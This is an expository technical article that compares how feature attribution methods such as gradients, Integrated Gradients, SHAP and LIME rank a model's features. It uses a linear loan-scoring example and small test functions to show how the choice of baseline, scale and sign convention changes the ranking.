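# How faithfully feature attribution methods reproduce a model's feature ranking

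## What is a model's feature ranking, and when has a method reproduced it?

Feature attribution is a group of techniques for explaining what a machine learning model does by giving a score to each part of its input. These parts are called features, such as income and savings for a model that scores loan applications, pixels for an image model, or words for a text model. The model is already trained, which means an algorithm has adjusted its internal numbers to fit a set of examples and those numbers no longer change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as a function that maps d numbers to one number, and an attribution as a list of d scores that divides the credit or blame for a prediction among the features.

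Attribution matters most for models too large to read, such as neural networks with millions of parameters. Gradient-based methods compute feature scores from the model's derivatives, so they need access to its internals, while model-agnostic methods such as SHAP and LIME need only its outputs. Sorting the features by score gives a feature ranking. A local ranking covers one input, such as one applicant, while a global ranking uses scores averaged over many inputs to describe the model's general behaviour.

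In practice, people use the order of the features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who worked with these methods. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable. But 21 described the set of top features, usually the first five to ten, as the most critical information they used, and 18 looked carefully at the order within that set. Sixteen also checked particular pairs, such as whether salary outranked credit score in a loan decision.

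Financial institutions use such rankings heavily. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which feature importance and SHAP were the explanation techniques that UK financial institutions used most. In the United States, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the consumer finance regulator's commentary on credit denials, requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a denial, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so the notice is in effect the top of a ranking. If the ranking is wrong, the lender has given a false reason, and the applicant may spend a year improving something that barely affected the decision. A wrong ranking can also keep a validator within the firm from noticing that a model relies on a feature it should not use. Biologists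 rank genes in a similar way to choose which to test further, and a wrong ranking there wastes experiments. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies this application in detail.

### One loan score, two rankings

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 3a + 2b + c, where a is income, b is savings and c is years at the current address. All three features are standardised, so zero is the average across applicants and one unit is one standard deviation. This is a white-box model, meaning anyone can see from the formula how it uses each feature. One applicant has a nearly average income (a = 0.1), above-average savings (b = 1) and a very long time at the same address (c = 3), so their score is 0.3 + 2 + 3 = 5.3.

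It seems that the formula should settle which feature matters most to the model. It doesn't.

| Feature | Weight (sensitivity) | Applicant's value | Weight × value (contribution) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income (a) | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Savings (b) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Years at address (c) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Sensitivity is how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. In a linear model, that is the feature's weight, so the order is income, savings, years at address. Contribution is how much the feature's actual value moved the output from what it would be at a reference input, called the baseline. In a linear model, that is the weight times the feature's distance from its baseline value. With the average applicant as the baseline, the order reverses to years at address, savings, income.

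Both orders are correct for the same formula, but they are useful for different purposes. An applicant who can improve one feature by a tenth of a standard deviation gains more from income, which adds 0.3 to the score, than from years at address, which adds 0.1. Years at address matters most for explaining why the score was 5.3 when the average applicant gets zero.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which sensitivity and contribution rank two features differently. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The prediction is more sensitive to the second investment, where an extra dollar adds $10 rather than $1.05. But if the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes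 $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. The paper calls sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", whereas *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the terms the other way round, treating the weights of a linear model as its global attribution and weight times value as its local one.

The same ambiguity arises when engineers trace faults in computer systems. *BALANCE* (2023) fits a linear model to an abnormal performance indicator and calls each candidate cause's weight a "tempting choice" of score. It rejects the weight because an indicator can be very sensitive to a cause that hardly changed during the fault. Instead, it uses the cause's contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the distance between the cause's abnormal value and its mean or median in normal operation.

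Legal authorities have not settled on one of the two either. The CFPB's suggested methods for choosing reasons identify the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, so they rank by contribution. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in a 2025 case on automated decisions that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. That is closer to sensitivity, though the variation need not be small.

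Ranking features by contribution still requires choosing a baseline. The CFPB accepts the average over all applicants or over those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose applicants near the pass mark average a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0, for a score of 3.5. Relative to this baseline, our applicant's contributions are −1.2 for income, 0 for savings and 3 for years at address. They add up to 1.8, the difference between the applicant's score of 5.3 and the baseline score of 3.5. This property is called completeness. Savings have dropped from second place to last, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) reports the same effect in a neural network, where a feature with a large score under one baseline can be nearly irrelevant under another.

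A sensitivity ranking also depends on the units in which the features are measured. If one standard deviation is $20,000 of income, $10,000 of savings and five years at an address, then the loan score rises by 0.00015 per dollar of income, 0.0002 per dollar of savings and 0.2 per year at the address. These raw weights rank years at address first and income last. Contributions do not change with the unit, because a unit that makes the weight smaller makes the distance it multiplies larger by the same factor. Comparing weights therefore makes sense only after the features are put on a common scale, usually by standardising them.

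Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two differing attributions is correct, since each is correct relative to its own assumptions. That is plainly right for linear models. But once the quantity, the baseline and the scale are fixed, the loan score has exactly one correct feature order, and a method that gives a different order is wrong.

### Measuring agreement

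The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is the Spearman correlation. For n features without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. It runs from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for a complete reversal. In the loan example, income ranks first by sensitivity and third by contribution, savings rank second in both, and years at address ranks third and then first. The differences are −2, 0 and 2, their squares sum to 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. So a method that computed contributions perfectly would get the worst possible mark from a tester who took the weights as the truth.

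Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear in the top k of both rankings, divided by k. It is cruder but closer to how practitioners read the output. For the loan applicant, the top-1 overlap is 0 and the top-2 overlap is 0.5, since savings is the only feature in both top-2 lists.

Spearman correlation penalizes swapping the first two features as much as swapping the last two, so in a model with hundreds of irrelevant features, the order of the irrelevant ones can dominate the score. Top-k overlap ignores order within the top k. Two random rankings of n features have an expected overlap of k/n, so overlap is high by chance when k is close to n. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on a dataset with seven features, where the expected overlap of two random rankings is 0.71 and the minimum possible is 0.6.

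That dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants, and the results on it suggest that reversals like the one in the loan example also happen with real models. Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on it and compared six attribution methods two at a time. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the Spearman correlation was negative on multiple defendants. Two methods that report plain or smoothed gradients agreed strongly with each other, and so did two that multiply gradients by the input or by its distance from a baseline. But each of the first two disagreed strongly with each of the other two, whichever model or measure the team used. One would expect this if the first two rank features by sensitivity and the other two by contribution. Koenen and Wright likewise attribute the disagreement mainly to how the methods measure effects, and much less to differences in quality.

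### From one applicant to many

The conflict between the two rankings can vanish when one averages over applicants. Sensitivity in the loan score is the same for everybody, so its global ranking is again income, savings, years at address. Contributions vary from person to person, and the standard way to combine them is to average their absolute values. Chen and colleagues build their global ranking of genes like this. For a linear model the average has a simple form:

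mean |contribution of j| = |weight of j| × mean |distance of j from the baseline|.

If the standardised features all have distributions of the same shape, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the weights alone determine the order. For normally distributed features, with the average applicant as baseline, the factor is about 0.80. The global contributions are 2.4 for income, 1.6 for savings and 0.8 for years at address. The global rankings have a Spearman correlation of 1, while the local rankings for our applicant have a correlation of −1.

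The condition about shape matters. We can replace income with a standardised flag for a past bankruptcy, which 1% of applicants carry, and keep a weight of 3 (the sign makes no difference here). Almost all applicants are very close to the average on this feature, so its mean absolute distance from the baseline is only 0.2. Its global contribution is about 0.6, below the 0.8 of years at address, even though its weight is three times as large. The ranking can also depend on how contributions are averaged. Averaging their squares and taking the root would rank the flag first, because every standardised feature has the same mean squared distance from its average.

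A study that uses a linear model with similarly shaped features and reports only global rankings cannot distinguish a method that measures sensitivity from one that measures contribution. Even a perfect result in such a study would reveal little about the explanation that any single applicant would receive. A local ranking by contribution is also a poor guide to which features matter in general because, as Koenen and Wright point out, a feature with a large weight gets a score near zero for anyone whose value lies near the baseline.

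### Signed or absolute scores

Scores can be negative, so a ranking depends on whether features are ordered by absolute size or by signed value. The contributions measured from the applicants near the pass mark were −1.2 for income, 0 for savings and 3 for years at address. Ordering them by absolute size gives years at address, income, savings, while ordering them by signed value gives years at address, savings, income. The Spearman correlation between the two orders is only 0.5, even though both come from the same scores.

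Features are commonly ranked by absolute value. Krishna and colleagues take the top k by magnitude, and according to Koenen and Wright, most tests that remove features in ranked order also use magnitude. This suits someone who wants to know which features had a large effect in either direction, but a method that got every sign wrong could still score a perfect 1. A lender who used such a method to explain a loan denial would list the applicant's strengths as the reasons for refusal. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 19 treated the sign as critical, and one described two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against the applicant.

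The convention matters even more when contributions are averaged. If the baseline is the average applicant, each feature's signed contributions in a linear model average to zero over all applicants, so they can't be used to rank features globally. A global ranking requires taking absolute values (or squares) before averaging.

The sign of a feature's contribution can also differ from the sign of the model's sensitivity to that feature. Income has a positive weight in the loan score, but its contribution is −1.2 for an applicant who earns less than the baseline. If we compare the signs of the gradient and the contribution here, they disagree even when both are correct.

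### Fidelity and its neighbours

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an attribution matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe it as accuracy about the reasoning process behind a prediction. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome.

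Looking at whether an attribution makes sense is not a reliable way to check it, because an odd result can come from either the attribution method or the model. A loan officer who sees years at address ranked above income may blame the method, when the model really does rely more on years at address for this applicant. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that people cannot reliably tell a faulty explanation from a flawed model. Ancona and colleagues add that human judges favour explanations close to their own expectations over those from methods that may track the model better.

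An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text model whose explanations highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

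Truth about the data is harder to separate from fidelity to the model, because some methods are designed to reflect relationships in the data. Chen and colleagues used US health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI). They then computed two versions of SHAP scores, which divide a prediction among features by averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be added. One version breaks the correlations between features when it fills in values for those not yet added, and it gave BMI a score of zero. The other preserves those correlations, and it gave BMI some credit because BMI is correlated with features the model uses.

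Chen and colleagues call the first version "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still makes the same distinction. By the standard of fidelity, crediting a feature that the model never sees is an error, but it can be useful to an auditor who suspects that a lender's model reconstructs a forbidden attribute from permitted ones. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes caused a drug response, the version that is true to the data, which respects correlations, also recovered more of those 40 genes than the other did. On loan data, Chen and colleagues reset applicants' features to the average in the order each version ranked them, and the ranking from the version that is true to the model lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This result follows almost directly from the arithmetic, since resetting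 a feature to the average in a linear model removes exactly its contribution. Still, the two experiments show that which version does better depends on the target, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use the process behind the training data as a stand-in for the model's own ranking.

A ranking is stable if it stays the same when someone reruns the method or retrains the model. A method that always listed features alphabetically would be perfectly stable but have no fidelity. Large changes between reruns on an unchanged model still count against a method, because it has returned several orders for a model that has only one.

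Changes after retraining are more ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many published tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. The loan score shows how the assumption can fail. If income and savings rose and fell in exact step among all of a lender's applicants, each applicant would get the same score from 3a + 2b + c as from 2a + 3b + c. But the first formula weights income most and the second weights savings most, so a method with high fidelity to sensitivity should report different rankings for them.

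Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so somebody will always find an input on which it fails, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. For large models, even the degree is hard to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. The loan score needs no proxy because its formula gives the correct order once the tester has chosen sensitivity or contribution, a scale or a baseline, and a rule for signs. The Spearman correlation or the top-k overlap with that order then measures how closely a method has reproduced it.

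## How do gradient methods, SHAP and LIME arrive at their rankings?

A neural network or a forest of decision trees has no short list of weights like the loan score's, so an attribution method has to compute a substitute. Different methods compute different substitutes, and two small functions show most of the differences. The plateau function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then stays at 1. In the product function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, each feature affects the output only when the other is nonzero.

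### Gradients and smoothed gradients

The plain gradient gives feature i the score ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output at the given input. This slope is the definition of sensitivity, so the method needs no baseline and has no approximation error. It requires a differentiable model and access to its internals. It also requires the least computation of the methods, since one forward and one backward pass through a network produce the scores of all features. For the product function at (1, 1), the slopes are 2x₁x₂ = 2 and x₁² = 1, so x₁ ranks first.

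At x = 2 the plateau function has a gradient of 0. As a sensitivity this is right, because a small change in x does nothing there. But the output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, and x is the only feature that could have made the difference. This is known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this very function to argue that gradients are unsuitable as attributions. They require a nonzero score for any feature that is the sole difference between the input and the baseline, if the two outputs differ. (Confusingly, they call this requirement "Sensitivity", although it concerns contribution.)

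In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) reach the opposite conclusion and recommend the gradient whenever the data are continuous and the classifier is differentiable. They want scores to be proportional to the change in output when a feature changes, and near the input only the gradient does this well. Each argument is sound for the quantity it addresses, which is sensitivity for Potyka and colleagues and contribution for Sundararajan and colleagues.

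In image networks the gradient has a more practical problem. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added noise too faint to see to an image and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly along the way. Their remedy is to make n noisy copies of the input and average the gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

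The SmoothGrad paper suggests a noise level of 10–20% of the range of the pixel values and reports little change in the pictures beyond 50 noisy copies. Using 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. These settings were chosen by eye, so they reflect how clear the pictures look more than how faithful they are to the model.

SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but of a blurred version of the model. Sarpong and Commey point out that its averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of a function whose output at each point is the original model's average output over the noise. This doesn't hold for versions that average absolute values. For the plateau function at x = 2, the expected score is the share of noisy copies that land below 1, which is about 2% for σ = 0.5 and 16% for σ = 1. For the product function, the expected scores are 2 and 1 + σ². x₁ stays first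 at ordinary noise levels, but the order reverses when σ is above 1, so the ranking depends partly on the noise level.

### From slopes to contributions

Gradient×Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is exactly the feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero, which the user doesn't choose. A feature whose value is zero therefore always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is encoded as 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

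For curved functions, Gradient×Input extrapolates the slope at the input back to zero. It gives the product function scores of 2 and 1, which add up to 3, although the output rises only from 0 to 1. It gives the plateau function a score of 2 × 0 = 0, so multiplying by the input does not fix saturation.

Integrated Gradients does cure it. Sundararajan and colleagues move in a straight line from a chosen baseline x′ to the input x, average the slope along the way, and multiply by the distance:

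IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the plateau function with baseline 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. For the product function with baseline (0, 0), the point on the line at step α is (α, α). The slopes there are 2α² and α², which integrate to 2/3 and 1/3 as α goes from 0 to 1.

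These scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, so completeness holds. It always holds for this method because, by the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the line is the sum over features of slope times distance. Integrating that rate gives the total change in output, and integrating each feature's term gives that feature's score.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. By completeness, the scores should add up to the difference in output, so if they don't, the program needs more points. With a baseline of zero and a single point at the input itself, the formula becomes Gradient×Input.

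The check can't detect a badly chosen baseline, because the scores add up for any baseline. If the baseline for the product function is (1, 0), x₁ doesn't change along the line and gets 0, while x₂ gets 1, so the ranking reverses. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image, or for text an input whose word vectors are all zero. Black is an awkward choice for images with important dark areas, for the same reason as in Gradient×Input. Tabular data rarely have an obvious "no signal" input. An applicant with zero income and zero savings is a particular and unusual applicant, so an average or a sample of real applicants is usually easier to defend.

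The straight line from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Any smooth path between them gives scores that satisfy completeness, but different paths divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role in the model and have the same values.

### The Shapley value

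Integrated Gradients moves all the features from baseline to input together. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, switches them one at a time. The change in output when a feature switches can depend on which others have switched already, so the Shapley value averages that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

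Here d is the number of features, S ranges over all sets of features that exclude i, called coalitions, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction is the probability that a random order places exactly the members of S before i. In any order, the changes from adding each feature sum to the total change in output. Their averages do too, so the contributions satisfy completeness.

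For the product function with baseline (0, 0), switching x₁ first leaves the output at 0, and then switching x₂ raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets it. Averaging the two orders gives both features a Shapley value of 1/2, whereas the gradient and Integrated Gradients both rank x₁ first. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the Shapley values would still be equal, while Integrated Gradients would give 100/101 to x₁. The Shapley value depends only on outputs at the corners, where every feature is at either its baseline or its actual value, and the two functions have the same outputs there.

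The tie also depends on the baseline being zero, where squaring has no effect because zero squared is still zero. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the outputs at the corners are 0.125, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, and the Shapley values are about 0.56 for x₁ and 0.31 for x₂.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods disagree more sharply. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, the smaller, limiting feature, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective, which seems fair. Both sets of scores are contributions measured from the same baseline, and both satisfy completeness. A model whose features interact can therefore have several correct contribution orders for a fixed baseline, whereas a linear model has exactly one. When there are several, a tester needs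 to say which is the target.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, argues for the Shapley value. It shows that, among explanations that assign each feature a fixed effect for being present, only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions: the effects add up to the output, absent features get nothing, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's effect is at least as large as before in every coalition. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, every coalition has the same output in x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂, so the last condition, called consistency, forces the two models to have identical scores. Someone who wants the square to affect the scores would reject that condition.

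The order in which features are added also affects their contributions in real models. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict survival on the Titanic. It predicted a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. Starting from the average prediction and adding sex, then class, then age, they got contributions of −19, −7 and +81 percentage points. When they added age before class, age contributed +27 points and class +48. Class's contribution changed sign because a second-class ticket helped a child far more than it helped the average male passenger. Averaging over the orders, SHAP gave +41 for age, +24 for class and −9 for sex, but a single number for class cannot show that its effect depends on age.

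### KernelSHAP

The exact formula needs the output for every coalition. With d features there are 2^d of them, or about a million for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by linear regression instead, using only the model's outputs:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions, each written as a list z of ones (present) and zeros (absent).
2. For each coalition, give the present features their actual values, fill in the absent ones from background data, and record the average output v(z).
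3. Give each coalition the weight π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) ], where |z| is the number of present features and C(d, |z|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
4. Fit φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients φᵢ are the scores.

Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions of features. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so in practice the fit must match the model's output for both exactly. As a result, φ₀ equals the baseline output, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and that baseline.

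In the product function, only two coalitions remain, {x₁} and {x₂}. Both have an output of 0 and the same weight, so the regression minimises φ₁² + φ₂² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The solution is φ₁ = φ₂ = 1/2, which matches the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee prove that these weights recover the Shapley values in general if the regression includes all coalitions. If it uses only a sample of them, the scores are estimates and vary from run to run.

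The number of model outputs needed is the number of coalitions times the number of background rows. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, explaining one applicant takes 200,000 model outputs, while Integrated Gradients takes at most a few hundred gradient computations.

### What stands in for an absent feature

Most models cannot take an input with missing values, so computing v(S) requires filling them in. The simplest way is to use a single baseline, as in the examples so far. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this Baseline Shapley, to distinguish it from a version that draws the baseline at random from a distribution. SHAP software normally does something close to the random version by averaging over a background dataset.

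*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that SHAP values computed by replacing absent features with values from background rows are the average of the Shapley values computed against each row separately. For a linear model, using the mean of the background rows as a single baseline gives the same values. For other models, the values can differ a lot. For example, if f(x) = x² and the background rows are −1 and 1, the contribution of x = 1 is 1 against their mean of 0. Against each row it is 0, because both rows have the same output as the input.

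Correlated features raise a harder question, which is whether the filled-in values should depend on the features already present. Independent filling, which the literature calls marginal or interventional, uses

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with the remaining features drawn from the background regardless of x_S.

Conditional filling (also called observational) uses

v(S) = average of f(X) over cases in which X_S = x_S.

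Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional formula, then assume the features are independent to make the computation practical. Under that assumption, the conditional formula gives the same values as independent filling, which KernelSHAP uses by default.

This can make a large difference, as in the loan example, where the score was 3a + 2b + c and the applicant had income a = 0.1, savings b = 1 and years at address c = 3. Independent filling gives contributions of 0.3, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. Suppose that the features are normally distributed, that income and years at address have a correlation of 0.6, and that savings are independent of both. Someone with c = 3 would then have an expected income of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

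When years at address comes before income, it raises the expected score by 3 directly and by another 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 through the income it predicts. Adding the applicant's true income then lowers the expected score by 5.1. When income comes first, it raises the expected score by 0.36, so its average contribution is (0.36 − 5.1)/2 = −2.37. The same averaging gives 5.67 for years at address. The contribution of savings is still 2, and the total is still 5.3.

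| Feature | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.3 | −2.37 |
| Savings | 2 | 2 |
| Years at address | 3 | 5.67 |

Income has moved from last place to second by absolute size. Its score is also negative now, although the applicant earns slightly more than average and the model rewards income. The negative score makes sense because the income is lower than expected for somebody who has lived so long at one address. But the model's formula doesn't make this comparison, so a lender who cited income as a reason for a denial on this basis would be describing the applicant pool as much as the model.

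Conditional filling is also why BMI got some credit in the mortality model, even though the model never used BMI. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a smaller example with the model f = x₁, where both features are 0 or 1 and x₂ tends to equal x₁. Independent filling always gives x₂ a score of zero. With conditional filling, if the features are equal 90% of the time, x₁ scores 0.3 and x₂ scores 0.2 at the input (1, 1). If they are always equal, each scores 0.25.

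Independent filling, however, creates unlikely inputs, such as 30 years at an address combined with the income of a new graduate. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the filled-in points for two correlated features, and some lie well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious issue, but points out that conditional filling requires a further model of how the features are related. An error in that model then becomes an error in the ranking. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that conditional values are much harder to estimate, and that independent filling can show whether a model uses BMI or weight, which helps with debugging.

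Independent filling therefore seems the better default for fidelity to the model. The model's outputs on unlikely inputs are real, even if nobody would submit those inputs. They become a problem when the model behaves erratically on such inputs and the user only cares about realistic applicants.

Training can also spread credit among correlated features. Chen and colleagues found that independent filling recovered more of the true genes when the model was an elastic net than when it was a lasso. Both are kinds of linear regression, but an elastic net tends to share weight among correlated features, while a lasso tends to pick one of them. The sharing is part of the elastic net itself, so a method with high fidelity should report it.

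### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple model around one input and reads the ranking from the simple model's coefficients. The steps are to generate altered versions of the input, get the model's output for each, weight each version by its closeness to the original, and fit a line. In the general form, LIME minimises

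Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where g is the linear model, D is a distance and Ω is a penalty that limits the number of features in g. Features that the penalty excludes have no score, so LIME may rank only the top ten or so. With 5,000 altered versions, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but an image classifier took about ten minutes per image.

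LIME is very close to KernelSHAP, which also runs a weighted linear regression on altered inputs. They differ mainly in their weights. LIME's weights are a reasonable guess at what "nearby" should mean, while Lundberg and Lee derived KernelSHAP's to produce Shapley values. LIME's scores therefore need not satisfy completeness.

LIME always fits a slope, but whether that slope measures sensitivity depends on the variables it uses. If they are the original features and the altered versions are close to the input, the slope approximates the gradient. Potyka and colleagues cite a proof that some natural configurations of LIME converge to a smoothed gradient, much like SmoothGrad. LIME then shares the gradient's weakness on the plateau function at x = 2, because the slope is 0 if all the altered versions stay above x = 1.

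For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues fit the line to ones and zeros that record whether a word or image patch is present. The slope for a word is then its contribution relative to a baseline in which the word is deleted.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes LIME's default version for tabular data in detail. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins holding equal shares of the training data. To create an altered input, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It then records a 1 for each feature that landed in the same bin as the original and a 0 for each that did not. Each altered input's weight depends only on how many features changed bins, and LIME fits its linear model to the ones and zeros.

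Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own weight for that feature, and that features the model doesn't use get zero apart from sampling noise. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they had already shown for a simplified version of LIME that the coefficients are proportional to the gradient, and warned that poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

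When LIME explains a linear model using many samples, each feature's score is the model's weight times the difference between the feature's average value in the original input's bin and its average over the other three bins. This difference can differ between features, so LIME doesn't necessarily rank them by sensitivity. The score is a kind of contribution, but with the bin's average in place of the feature's actual value.

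For the loan applicant, LIME ranks savings first, while sensitivity puts income first and contribution puts years at address first. If the features are normally distributed and the samples reflect the average of each bin, the bin averages are about −1.27, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.27. Savings and years at address are both in the top bin, which is 1.69 above the average of the others. Income is in the third bin, 0.43 above the average of the others. The scores are about 3 × 0.43 = 1.3 for income, 2 × 1.69 = 3.4 for savings and 1.7 for years at address. LIME treats a value three standard deviations above average the same as a value one standard deviation above, because both fall in the top bin.

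A test of LIME on a linear model can therefore give quite different results depending on whether the tester left binning on. The feature values and their distribution also affect the results.

### Changing one feature at a time

Occlusion replaces one feature with a baseline value and records how far the output falls: f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced). This difference is the feature's contribution. Scoring all d features requires only d + 1 model outputs and no access to the model's internals. For images, people usually replace a patch of pixels rather than a single one. The score equals the feature's marginal contribution when it is added last in a Shapley ordering, so occlusion uses only one coalition per feature, while the Shapley value uses all of them.

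Occlusion scores a feature by how much the output changes when that feature alone is set to its baseline. In a linear model, these scores equal the Shapley values and add up to the total change in output. With interactions, they need not add up. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1 and the scores total 2, although the output changes by only 1. When two features are substitutes, the total can instead be too low. For max(x₁, x₂) at the same point and baseline, removing either feature changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a zero, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

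Permutation importance applies the same idea to a whole dataset. It shuffles one column among the rows, which breaks that feature's link with everything else, and measures how much the model's error grows. This ranks features across the dataset but not for individual predictions, and it requires the true answers as well as the model's outputs. The model must run over the data once for each shuffle of each feature. Like independent filling, shuffling creates unlikely combinations of values when features are correlated.

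In a linear model fitted by least squares, permuting a feature raises the expected squared error by twice the squared weight times the feature's variance. So permutation importance ranks standardised features by the size of their weights, as global sensitivity does. It would therefore rank the rare bankruptcy flag first, although the flag came last by average absolute contribution.

The table lists what each method requires and returns. The compute requirements are for one input, except for permutation importance. The last column gives the scores for the product function at (1, 1), using (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one.

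| Method | Returns | Baseline | Access | Cost | Scores for x₁²x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Sensitivity | None | Derivatives | 1 gradient | 2, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Sensitivity of a blurred model | None, but a noise level | Derivatives | About 50 gradients | 2, 1 + σ² |
| Gradient×Input | Contribution, exact if linear | Zero, implied | Derivatives | 1 gradient | 2, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Contribution | One chosen input | Derivatives | 20–300 gradients | 2/3, 1/3 |
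| KernelSHAP | Contribution | Background data | Outputs | Coalitions × background rows | 1/2, 1/2 |
| LIME on raw features | Approximate sensitivity | None, but a neighbourhood | Outputs | Thousands of outputs | Near 2, 1 if the neighbourhood is small |
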